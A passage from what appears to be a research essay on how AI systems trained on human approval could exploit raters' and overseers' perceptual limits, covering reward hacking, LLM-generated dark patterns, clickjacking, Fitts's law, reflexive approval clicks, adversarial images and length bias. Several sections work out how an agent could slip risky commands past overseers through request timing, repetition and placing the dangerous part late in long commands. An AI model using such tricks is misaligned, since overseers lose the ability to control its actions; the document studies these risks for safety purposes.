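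They then trained the chatbot against the predictor, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and training reinforced the best-scoring one. This can quickly make a feature more common. If one reply in ten has a feature that the predictor always scores above replies without it, the best of four has it 34 percent of the time. Training ran for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, enough to compare millions of candidate replies without showing any to a user.

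In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the version trained without that reward, so optimizing for the predictor also worked on people. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. But too much weight on hearts also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

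The farewells exploit something close to a low-level quirk. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a goodbye invites one whether or not the conversation was useful. The example is imperfect because a goodbye is also content, and some users may simply like it.

However, a predictor has its own weaknesses, and optimization will find those too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as constant as they could. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority view with reward models' choices. Across five features, exaggeration had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a strong reward model's (+0.36). On jargon and vagueness, reward models'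 choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

A chatbot trained against such a reward model might therefore fill its answers with jargon that the model scores highly but human raters don't. New ratings should expose that flaw. But if a trick also fools the raters, new ratings will confirm the reward model's error. Repeated rounds of rating and retraining should therefore remove the reward model's mistakes except those that people share.

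### Patterns already in the training data

Language models learn from web pages that companies have spent years tuning with A/B tests. A model can reproduce the results of those tests without running any itself. In the worked example, this means starting with a larger p.

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build pages for an invented shoe shop with ChatGPT. After a first draft, each person twice asked for changes to serve a business goal, such as getting more newsletter sign-ups. The researchers excluded anyone whose prompts named design elements or used words like "force", so ChatGPT chose the methods. Fourteen of the 20 first drafts contained no deceptive designs, but all 20 final versions contained at least one, with an average of five. ChatGPT never warned anyone about them, and in one case it explained that the page would "leverage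 psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". Only four participants expressed concerns about the results.

The request for more sales clearly caused much of the deceptive design. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the goal by varying what four language models were asked to achieve. The models wrote 1,080 components for shopping sites, such as carts and sign-up forms, and designers checked each one for deceptive designs.

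| Instructions to the model | Components with at least one deceptive design |
|---|---|
| No goal stated | 52.5% |
| Business goals, such as maximizing sales | 68.3% |
| Usability goals, such as clear feedback | 46.7% |

About half the components contained a deceptive design even when nobody had asked for more sales, but the definition of deceptive was broad. About a fifth of the instances were button colours meant to stir a feeling, such as red for urgency, and about a tenth were missing information, such as a sign-up form without a privacy notice. In the browser experiment with cookie banners, greying out the alternatives had little or no effect, so many of these designs may hardly change anyone's behaviour. Obstruction, which had the strongest effect in that experiment, made up only 3.4 percent of the instances, so the models seem to use mostly weak tricks by default.

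The models also don't use deceptive designs in the same proportions as the web. Interface interference, which includes visual steering and hidden information, accounted for 63.2 percent of the models' deceptive designs, compared with 5.6 percent in an earlier survey of human-made shopping sites. Those sites relied mostly on social pressure and urgency. Part of the difference comes from the task, since a single shopping cart has no natural place for customer testimonials. The complete pages that Krauß and colleagues collected contained many testimonials and false discounts.

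Models produced only somewhat fewer deceptive designs when told to behave better. In a follow-up on a subset of models and components, Chen and colleagues found deceptive designs in 54.2 percent of components with no stated goal, 48.6 percent with an instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns, and 38.9 percent with a list of twelve human values to respect. Each group had 72 components, so the differences could be chance.

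These patterns also appear in conversation. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Other language models judged the replies. They found a dark pattern in 48 percent of conversations, ranging from 30 percent for the best model to 61 percent for the worst. The most common was "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it, which appeared in 79 percent of the relevant conversations. "User retention", or trying to build a false sense of friendship, appeared in 77 percent, and sycophancy in 13 percent.

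These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts invited the behaviour, and the models date from 2022 to 2024. DarkBench is also weak evidence about low-level quirks, because most of its categories concern content. One of them, harmful generation, covers things like advice for committing crimes, which exploits no quirk of the reader. Sneaking still matters for oversight, because an overseer often reads an agent's summary of a change instead of the change itself.

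These studies show that models can already produce dark patterns, so a model trained on approval would not have to discover them by chance. None of the studies shows a model using a dark pattern to get its own work approved.

### What different systems can control

A text-only assistant controls its words and their formatting but can't move a button. That may not limit it much, because *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that people readily overlook some manipulation in plain text. In the study, 34 participants saw pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. They quickly noticed intrusions on privacy and false claims of authority. They often missed flattery and wordiness or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task, as overseers usually are.

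A system that generates interfaces controls far more, including the layout, the defaults and the number of screens, and its code can respond to what a person is doing. Some of the shoe-shop pages had countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes, and some opened a pop-up when the visitor moved the mouse towards the button that closes the tab, before any click. The risky case for oversight is when a company asks a coding agent to build the screen employees use to review the agent's own work.

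An agent that decides when to ask for permission can exploit timing and repetition without rewording its request. Suppose an overseer has a 10 percent chance of approving a doubtful action each time the agent asks. If the answers are independent, three requests give a 27 percent chance of at least one approval. Real overseers might become more suspicious with each request, or they might give in. An agent could also gain by asking when people are busy. Kran and colleagues point out that nagging could appear in models that send push notifications, but their own test could not detect it because it used only one prompt and one reply.

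The way a system is trained limits which of these tricks it can find. A reward model that scores only text has no information about the time of day or the position of the mouse, so training against it can't teach an agent to exploit either, for example by asking when the overseer is busy. The agent would have to learn such tricks from live overseers or copy them from examples.

### Would flattery come first?

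A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect low-level quirks to play almost no part. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, and in consumer experiments the order of the buttons had an effect of less than 4 points. Flattery, false confidence and false claims to have finished the job may earn much more, and they need only plain text, which every language model controls. A system would then learn these first, and training would put little pressure on it to exploit low-level quirks as well.

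The argument is strongest when the tricks exclude each other. Let the model choose option i with probability p_i, and let g_i be the approval that this option gains. The slope for option i is then

p_i(g_i − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average gain over everything the model currently does. Once the model nearly always uses a flattering trick worth 10 points, ḡ is close to 10 points, and the slope for a trick worth 2 points is negative. Training then makes the smaller trick rarer.

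But most presentation tricks can be combined with flattery. A reply can praise the user and also be long and full of headings. If the gains add up, the slope for the smaller trick is still p(1 − p)d, however successful the flattery is. Meta's chatbot, for example, picked up both a bubbly tone and a habit of saying goodbye from the same reward. But approval can't exceed 100 percent, so a system whose overseers already approve nearly everything has little to gain from any trick.

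Flattery doesn't always earn more reward than formatting. When Bharadwaj and colleagues offered people a flattering and a neutral version of the same answer, people chose the flattering one only about half the time, so the flattery gained nothing. By contrast, in a sample of the data used to train the reward models, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. A reward model that matched this preference would score the answer with the list about 0.64 points higher. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the answers with lists may also have been better in other ways, and the flattery was crude, with lines like "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Subtler flattery might do better. AI judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, so flattery may earn more than formatting wherever an AI model does the rating.

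Developers can also change which trick earns the most reward. After the GPT-4o episode, they have good reason to penalise flattery, and a penalty lowers ḡ. If the 10-point trick no longer earns reward, the slope for the 2-point trick turns positive again, unless developers have found and penalised that too.

The sceptic's case is weakest for approval prompts, where a developer decides whether to let an agent run a command. The developer has little use for compliments, and the command contains few words that the agent could embellish, but the agent can still affect the number, length and timing of the prompts.

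## Clicks that do not express a decision

Advertisers pay for clicks, so they have a reason to find out how many are mistakes. Someone reading the news on a phone can touch an advertisement by accident, land on the advertiser's page and leave at once. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) attributes unintentional clicks mostly to mobile pages that put other clickable elements close to the ads. The software records accidental and deliberate clicks the same way, so analysts can only infer which were accidental from how soon the person came back, for example by counting any visit under three seconds as an accident.

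Accidental clicks also distort what systems learn from click data. *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (2018) sorted visits from several Yahoo apps into accidental, short and long ones. Yahoo's existing model for predicting ad clicks performed better with live users after it was trained on data without the accidental clicks. The earlier version had presumably learned, in part, to predict which ads people would click by accident.

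An overseer's accidental clicks are harder to find than accidental taps on ads. A person who taps an ad by accident comes straight back, but a developer who approves a command by accident may carry on working while the command runs.

### Attention

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Akhawe and colleagues also draw on two less familiar limits of perception, filtering and crowding. In filtering, the brain starts to ignore part of a screen that keeps moving without telling the viewer anything useful, so a person can fail to notice a button there. In crowding, neighbouring objects make a thing harder to recognise, especially at the edge of vision, so a person can notice something without recognising it.

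Software can check whether a button is visible much more easily than whether anyone has noticed it. In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012) tested attacks and a defence on 2,064 people, and the attacks succeeded between 43 and 98 percent of the time. They concluded that clickjacking works by showing a sensitive button out of context. Their defence has the browser check that everything relevant was visible to the user before she clicked, and that she had enough time to see it. The proposed web standard that Akhawe and colleagues criticised adopted the core of this idea.

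Even when an approval prompt shows all of a long command, including a dangerous last part, the developer may look only at the first few words.

### Aim

A person who has noticed the right button still has to hit it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed that the difficulty of reaching a target depends on its distance relative to its size. MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, gives the version that researchers now prefer:

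MT = a + b log₂(D/W + 1).

MT is the average time the movement takes, D is the distance to the centre of the target, and W is the target's width. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. Fitts borrowed the logarithm from information theory, treating the distance as a signal and the width as the noise allowed in a person's aim, so difficulty is measured in bits. For a distant target, doubling the distance or halving the width adds about one bit.

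Suppose an approval screen has an "approve" button 200 pixels wide, centred 100 pixels from the mouse pointer, and a "deny" button 40 pixels wide, centred 600 pixels away. The difficulties are

approve: log₂(100/200 + 1) = log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits

deny: log₂(600/40 + 1) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

Zheng and Wang, in *Exploring Fitts' Law in Web Browsing*, recorded the mouse movements of 1,047 visitors to an internet forum and estimated b at 146 milliseconds per bit. At that rate, denying takes about half a second longer than approving. The half-second figure is rough because the pointer in this example starts at the edge of the "approve" button, and the law is unreliable for very easy movements. It also describes an average. In the forum data, average times fitted the law almost perfectly, but individual movements differed from the prediction by 46 percent on average.

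Half a second is unlikely to change a decision that anyone cares about. In the cookie experiment by Farronato and colleagues, an extra screen that took people about four seconds removed most refusals.

The larger risk comes from hurrying. Fitts's law assumes that people miss about 4 percent of the time. Wobbrock, Cutrell and colleagues (2008), in *An Error Model for Pointing Based on Fitts' Law*, worked out how this rate changes when they move faster. If someone takes a time t to reach a target at distance D, her clicks scatter around its centre in a bell curve, with 96 percent of them inside a width of

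W_t = D / (2^((t − a)/b) − 1).

When people take less time to reach a button, their clicks scatter more widely, and any click outside the real button misses. With Zheng and Wang's constants (a is 48 milliseconds), the "deny" button above takes about 630 milliseconds to reach. Someone who takes 10 percent less time would miss on about 13 percent of attempts, and someone who takes 20 percent less would miss on about 28 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since the constants come from people browsing at their own pace.

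Wobbrock and colleagues tested the error model on 16 people, who clicked in time with a metronome. The model accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in error rates across 90 combinations of target size, distance and speed. Size affected errors more than distance did, so shrinking a "deny" button should cause more misses than moving it farther away.

Small targets are even harder to hit on a touchscreen. In a phone experiment, MacKenzie used no target narrower than about 6 millimetres because smaller ones had produced very high error rates in pilot tests.

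A reviewer who misses a button and clicks an empty part of the screen only has to click again. If the "approve" button is next to "deny", a reviewer aiming for "deny" will sometimes click "approve" instead.

#### The Fortnite purchase button

In December 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, of using dark patterns to get players to buy things unintentionally. A player could spend the game's virtual currency with a single button press. According to the FTC, the game sometimes charged players who were trying to wake it from sleep mode or who pressed a button while it was loading.

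Other purchases came from the layout of the buttons. On phones, the button for previewing an item was very close to the button for buying it, the FTC alleged. On the PlayStation controller, the cross previewed some items and the square bought them, but for other items the functions were reversed. A player used to one arrangement could therefore press the button she meant to press and still buy something by mistake. One customer wrote that he had "fat-fingered the 'Square' button" when he only wanted to rotate a costume and look at it.

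Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. These included accidental presses, but many were from parents about purchases their children had made on purpose.

Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, and in June 2025 the FTC (2025) put total refunds at nearly $200 million. The FTC's final order bars Epic from charging people without their affirmative consent. Because Epic settled, no court ruled on the allegations. In *Epic FTC Settlement and moving beyond long-standing industry practices*, Epic Games describes one-button purchases as a common industry convenience and says players now have to hold the button down to buy.

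The FTC's account also describes how Epic decided to keep such designs. One employee called the lack of a confirmation screen "a bit of a dark UX pattern" (UX means user experience). Epic decided against adding one, partly out of concern that it would reduce "impulse purchases". The designer of the refund process had deliberately put the refund option in an obscure place, and he reported that no player in the latest round of tests had found it. When he asked whether to make it easier to find, a superior answered, "it is perfect where it is at." An automated search that scored layouts by how few refunds they produced would also have kept that layout.

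### Timing

Even a person who sees the problem may see it too late to stop a click. Psychologists study this with the stop-signal task, in which participants press a left or right key to match an arrow but must not press if a second signal appears. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual explanation, the race model. The arrow starts a process that produces a key press, and the stop signal starts another that cancels it. The person presses the key if the first process finishes before the second.

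The same model can describe a click. A click escapes if

launch time < stop-signal delay + stopping time.

The launch time is how long the person takes to click when nothing stops her. The stop-signal delay is the time between the prompt and the appearance of a reason to stop, and the stopping time is how long she then needs to cancel the movement. *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* explains that the share of clicks she fails to cancel equals the share of ordinary launch times that are shorter than the stop-signal delay plus the stopping time.

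Researchers can't measure stopping time directly, because a successful stop produces no response to time, so they estimate it from failed stops. In an example from *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control*, the stop signal came 100 milliseconds after the arrow on average, and participants failed to stop half the time. Half of their ordinary responses took less than 300 milliseconds. Stopping must therefore have finished about 300 milliseconds after the arrow, which gives a stopping time of about 200 milliseconds from the stop signal.

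Suppose a developer approves prompts by reflex. She starts her click an average of 500 milliseconds after a prompt appears, and these times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. She needs 200 milliseconds to cancel a click once she sees a reason to. The delay is the time between the prompt appearing and her eyes reaching the dangerous part of the command.

| Delay before she sees the danger | Stopping finishes at | Clicks that escape |
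|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 300 ms | 2% |
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 16% |
| 300 ms | 500 ms | 50% |
| 400 ms | 600 ms | 84% |

If she sees the danger a tenth of a second later, at 300 milliseconds instead of 200, the share of escaped clicks triples. An agent that writes its own commands can partly influence this delay, because it decides how long the command is and where the risky part comes. The calculation applies only to reflexive answers, since a developer who reads for five seconds before answering has plenty of time to stop.

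The simple model probably underestimates the problem when a warning is faint. Verbruggen and colleagues note that people sometimes fail to stop even when the stop signal appears at the same time as the arrow, which suggests that the stopping process never began. They recommend conspicuous signals partly because they might make these failures rarer. They also advise experimenters to put stop signals on only about a quarter of trials, because people who expect a stop signal start waiting for it. Overseers who almost never see a dangerous request have even less reason to wait, apart from any habit that repeated prompts create.

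#### A game that collected webcam permissions

Web browsers ask the user before they let a site turn on the webcam. In *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions*, Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020) tested whether a game could get players to grant that permission by accident. Players had to click as fast as possible to lift a basketball into a net. As they clicked, the browser's permission dialog appeared with its "allow" button under the pointer or finger. The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different group of 40 people.

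| Browser | Safeguard | People tricked |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on Android phones | None | 38 (95%) |
| Safari on Mac computers | None | 29 (72%) |
| Chrome on Mac computers | A short delay before the dialog accepts clicks | 19 (47%) |

In the Safari group, seven of the 11 people who escaped did so only because their pointer had drifted off the game's button. The other four stopped clicking when the dialog appeared. In the Chrome group on Mac computers, all 21 who escaped had noticed the dialog, and 14 of them stopped playing at once.

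The researchers write that Chrome's safeguard reduced the chance of fooling users by 52 percent, but 52 percent is roughly the share of people who weren't fooled. The share of people tricked was 25 percentage points lower in Chrome than in Safari. With only 40 people per group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 46 points, and the two browsers also differ in where the dialog appears and what its buttons look like. The delay probably helped, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

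The race model explains why the game worked so well. Someone who clicks ten times a second makes about two more clicks in the 200 milliseconds it takes her to stop. Phone users said it was extremely difficult not to press "allow", and only two of the 38 who pressed it even weakly suspected they had seen a permission dialog.

Ignorance of web permissions also contributed. Nine of the 19 people tricked in desktop Chrome realised that they had pressed "allow", but they didn't know the dialog and couldn't tell what they had agreed to. Only 42 percent of all participants had any experience with web permissions. Developers who use a coding agent know what its prompts are for, and they rarely click ten times a second. But they type quickly, and if a prompt appears while they are typing a sentence, their next keystroke can answer it by accident.

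### Five effects, five human limits

Akhawe and colleagues tested all three kinds of failure in one study. They built five browser games, each based on a different limit of perception or movement, and measured how many players clicked on an imitation Facebook "Like" button. The button stayed fully visible for at least a second before the click, longer than the proposed standard's default requirement of 0.8 seconds. They recruited players online in 2013 and paid them 20 to 30 cents for a game of about two minutes.

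| Effect | Human limit behind it | Players counted | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable pointer | People correct their aim automatically when the pointer seems to go off course | 71 | 99% |
| Peripheral vision | People see little detail away from where they are looking | 86 | 55% |
| Click timing | A practised response to a cue can start before the person notices a reason to stop | 62 | 53% |
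| Fast motion | The brain places a moving object ahead of its true position, so people overshoot | 79 | 29% |
| Motor adaptation | The brain links practised movements into a chain that is hard to interrupt | 90 | 20% |

The study had 568 participants, but the players counted in the table add up to 388. The researchers left out those who said afterwards that they had clicked on purpose, and those who hadn't seen the button but wouldn't have minded "liking" the game. Someone who clicks on a button she never saw has made no decision, even if she doesn't object to the result, so this second exclusion removes some people whom the game had tricked. But leaving out the people who clicked on purpose exaggerates the share of all players who clicked by mistake. Counting every excluded player as not tricked gives a range of about 17 to 57 percent, instead of 20 to 99.

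By either calculation, a visible button wasn't enough to protect people. The researchers consider their rates a lower bound, because real websites would probably require a button to be visible for no more than half a second and a determined attacker could combine several effects. That may be true for web users playing a game, but not necessarily for overseers, who have more to lose than an unwanted "Like" and are not usually chasing targets around a screen. The study also reports no control version of the games to show how many people would click a stray "Like" button anyway.

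The researchers found no relation between success and the players' age, sex or type of device. If that is right, choosing different overseers would not help much. But with 62 to 90 people per game, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Control of the screen

The unstable pointer had the strongest effect but is the hardest for an AI system to use, because a program must hide the real pointer and draw a false one. An AI system would also need control over what appears on the screen and where to use the effects based on fast motion and peripheral vision, or to change the button sizes and positions that matter in Fitts's law. An agent could use these effects only if someone let it build or modify the page on which people review its work.

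Motor adaptation needs less control over the layout. The experiment's designers chose where each target appeared, but an ordinary approval prompt already puts "yes" in a predictable place. An agent that sends many similar requests could train an overseer in the same sequence of movements without changing the layout.

The permission game is the closest match to an agent that asks for approval. The browser drew the dialog, so the website couldn't change its wording or buttons. The website controlled only its own page and when the dialog appeared. A coding agent also influences when a prompt appears, because its attempt to run a command triggers the prompt. It would gain most from this if it could tell when the developer was typing, which many agents can't.

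People designed all of these effects. Akhawe and colleagues drew on perception research and built their games by hand. One game adjusted its speed to each player's success, but it followed a rule the researchers had written. They didn't record how people played, and they expected that an attacker with such data could adapt the effects and make them stronger. Hazhirpasand and colleagues came a little closer to an automatic search by running 20 preliminary tests to find the best moment for the dialog to appear. A system rewarded for each permission users granted could do the same kind of tuning itself, with many more trials.

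Some of the effects would be much easier to learn than others. The unstable pointer has several parts that do little on their own, so random variation would almost never produce all of them together. A model could copy the trick from published research, if it had control of a screen. Good timing for a request is easier to discover, because an agent's requests already arrive at different times, and each answer gives it some evidence about which times work.

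## Ratings shifted by how a thing looks

A rater who compares two answers makes a judgement, unlike a player who clicks a hidden "Like" button, and she can often take as long as she wants. Her choice can still depend on things that don't make an answer better, such as how confident it sounds. Researchers have even shifted people's choices with image changes that a viewer could easily dismiss as noise.

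### Changes to the pixels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Suppose a neural network sorts photos into categories, and an attacker wants it to label a photo of a cat as a dog. The attacker searches for an altered photo X′ that minimises

−log P(dog | X′)

without changing any colour value by more than a small amount ε, on a scale from 0 to 255. The search works much like training, except that it adjusts the photo and leaves the network alone. It often ends with a photo that the network confidently labels "dog" and that any person would call a cat.

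Such changes seemed to have no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed each change against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool a system the attacker has no access to. They also blurred the networks' input as the eye does away from the centre of vision. Participants saw each photo for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

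People made more mistakes on the altered photos. Because any damage to a photo can cause mistakes, the researchers also tested photos with the same alteration turned upside down, which adds just as much noise but no longer lines up with the animal. People made fewer mistakes on these than on photos with the upright alteration, although the difference was borderline for snakes and spiders. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted animal more than half the time. Blurring alone wouldn't explain this, because it wouldn't make an aeroplane look more like a dog than a cat.

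People generally weren't fooled when they could look for as long as they liked, so this weakness could have been limited to hurried viewing. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. People saw two versions of the same photo side by side and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. They couldn't choose by identifying the photo's real subject, because it was the same in both versions. The alterations were also smaller, between 2 and 16 levels instead of 32.

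| People | The two versions | Choices beyond 50% that matched the networks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat made more cat-like; the same cat made less cat-like | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | Another object altered towards "cat"; the same object with that alteration mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| 389 | Another object altered towards "cat"; the same object altered towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

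The experiment in the first row has a weakness, because an alteration might make a cat look less cat-like simply by blurring it. Mirroring the alteration keeps the amount of noise equal, but the noise may still be easier to see in one version than in the other. The experiment in the last row addresses both problems. The researchers showed people the same pair of photos and sometimes asked which looked more like a cat, sometimes which looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the sharper photo would give the same answer to both questions and match the networks exactly half the time. The disadvantage is that the questions are close to nonsense, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

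When no colour value changed by more than 2 levels, the effect was still reliable but tiny. In the cat-or-truck type of experiment, people's choices matched the alteration 52 percent of the time with changes this small, compared with 85.3 percent for a neural network that the researchers hadn't used to design the alterations.

The effect on people can still be large, depending heavily on which network is used to design the alteration. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Such networks seem to rely on features closer to those that people use. Participants saw each photo for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the strongest alterations, about 90 percent of their answers did not name the original animal. When an alteration was designed to suggest a particular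 animal, people chose that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

These alterations were larger than those of Veerabadran and colleagues, and they may not have fooled people. If a network adds enough dog-like texture to a picture of a cat, "dog" becomes a fairly reasonable answer. But the comparison with the ordinary network still shows that alterations made with a better model of human vision influence people much more strongly.

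### How far people and networks agree

Some earlier claims about people and adversarial images were too strong. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a "bagel" or a "pinwheel". People guessed the network's label correctly 74 percent of the time when they had two options. When they chose from 48 labels, 88 percent of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

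Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that the 88 percent is a share of participants, not of answers. A participant could count as agreeing with the network after matching it on only 2 of 48 images, a threshold that about 45 percent of blindfolded participants would have met. The average participant matched the network on about 10 percent of images, compared with 2 percent expected by chance.

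They then ran their own experiment with four options per image. People agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time when the wrong options were random, but only 28.5 percent of the time when the wrong options shared an obvious feature with the image, such as an orange curve. That is barely above the 25 percent expected by chance. People had apparently been making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes.

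This criticism came before Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments and doesn't apply to them directly. Dujmović and colleagues also accepted that the effect Elsayed and colleagues had found was real but small. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that people see the way neural networks do, but it matters less for oversight, because a rater who guesses from a superficial texture still records a choice.

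### When two candidates are nearly equal

A bias of 5 points would rarely make anyone mistake a cat for a truck. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made few errors when they had to classify a single altered photo. The bias appeared because the experiment gave them no other basis for choosing.

Raters are often in a similar position, because a developer may ask them to compare two answers the same model wrote to the same question. Under the formula that reward models use, a trick that makes an answer win 55 percent of comparisons with an equally good one adds ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points, to its score. The trick affects the rater's choice less as the difference in quality grows.

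| Quality lead of the better candidate | Weaker one wins without the trick | Weaker one wins with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points (equal) | 50% | 55% |
| 2 points | 12% | 14% |
| 4 points | 1.8% | 2.2% |

So the trick hardly ever makes a rater prefer a bad answer to a good one, but it can change which of two similar answers she prefers. Its influence can therefore grow as a model improves, if the model's answers become harder to tell apart. The rater would be unlikely to notice a bias that changes one choice in twenty, and a developer would need about 800 comparisons to detect it reliably.

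Few overseen systems could use pixel-level changes at present. A model that writes text doesn't control pixels. An image generator trained on human ratings does, but it would probably learn to exploit the reward model instead of the raters, since neural networks are much easier to fool with such changes than people are. There are also easier ways to mislead someone visually. For example, a simulated robot hand appeared to grasp a ball just by being in the right position in front of the camera.

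The same arithmetic applies to features that any language model can control, such as length and tone, and these sometimes have much larger measured effects on people.

### Order on the page

If software randomly decides which answer appears first, position is unrelated to quality, so any preference for a position is a quirk of the raters. They might read the first answer more carefully, or save effort by stopping once they have seen something good enough.

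Careful studies of human raters usually randomise the order of the answers, so that a preference for one position adds noise without favouring either answer. Such studies therefore have little reason to report how strong the preference was. In the browser experiment with cookie banners, moving "accept" to the top gained less than 4 points, but raters comparing long texts might behave quite differently. Recent measurements of order effects come mainly from AI judges, whose biases differ from people's.

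A rating platform can shuffle the order of two answers but not the order of items within an answer, so an agent that proposes three plans still chooses which to list first.

### Length

On some public platforms, users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 such votes on models that search the web. They fitted the votes with the formula that reward models use, plus a term for the difference in length between the two answers. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for questions about scientific literature, compares this term across four platforms. The last column below converts the term into the chance that an answer one unit longer, on the normalised scale these analyses use, beats an otherwise equal one.

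| Platform | Length coefficient | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | 0.33 | 58% |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |

Platforms can use such coefficients to correct their rankings for style, but the coefficients don't explain why people prefer longer answers. "Otherwise equal" means equal in the features the analysts included, and a longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted. Miroyan and colleagues found that the coefficient fell to 0.156 for questions that asked for a fact. This suggests that users don't reward length blindly, since a long reply adds little when someone wants a date or a name.

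The preference for longer answers may disappear once an analysis accounts for content. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons made by 102 researchers, controlling for which models wrote the answers and how much each answer said that the other didn't. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation was 1.2 points less likely to win, a difference that could be due to chance. One with more unique content was 4.2 points more likely to win. But in a second data set, with only 169 comparisons by annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them, the same increase in length made an answer 21.4 points more likely to win. The discrepancy may be due to differences between the two groups, or the smaller data set may be unreliable.

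An experiment with lawyers comes closer to showing cause and effect. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising attorneys to compare them. The better document was also longer in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so the attorneys could have been choosing by length. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the weaker documents until they were longer than the best ones. Twelve attorneys then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the order randomised.

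Before the change, they preferred the best document 70.3 percent of the time. Afterwards they preferred it only 43.7 percent of the time. The researchers separate quality (Q) from length (L) by assuming that the rewriting reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437.

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the better document's original advantage. With only 12 attorneys, the estimate is rough, and quality's share could be from 6 to 57 percent. The assumption is also doubtful, because a model asked for a longer legal analysis may add useful points. Even so, the result is worrying, because the attorneys were experienced and were judging work in their own field.

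In the original comparisons, how much the documents differed in length hardly mattered. The attorneys chose the better document 64.0 percent of the time when the difference was smallest and 65.7 percent when it was largest. They may have responded to which document was longer, with little regard for how much longer. If so, a model could gain most of the benefit by writing slightly more than its competitor.

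Length is a reasonable cue when a reader needs detail, but it becomes a shortcut when she relies on it instead of checking the detail. Favouring length isn't much of a perceptual quirk, since readers can tell a short text from a long one. People also don't always prefer more text. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found that Reddit users tended to favour concise, informal replies to questions about academic life. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that paid raters preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive.

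### Formatting and citations

The evidence on formatting is much thinner. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people usually chose an answer with a list over one without, but the answers with lists may also have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with and without headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people judged 30 pairs each and preferred the formatted version 57 percent of the time. With 60 judgements, the true figure could plausibly be between 44 and 69 percent, so they may have had no preference.

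Headings and lists are often a reasonable cue because they help readers find things. But they can also make an answer look better organised than its reasoning is, and a rater who relies on that look is taking a shortcut. Bold type might also affect perception, by drawing the eye to an answer's strongest claims and away from its weakest, although the 30-pair study didn't test this.

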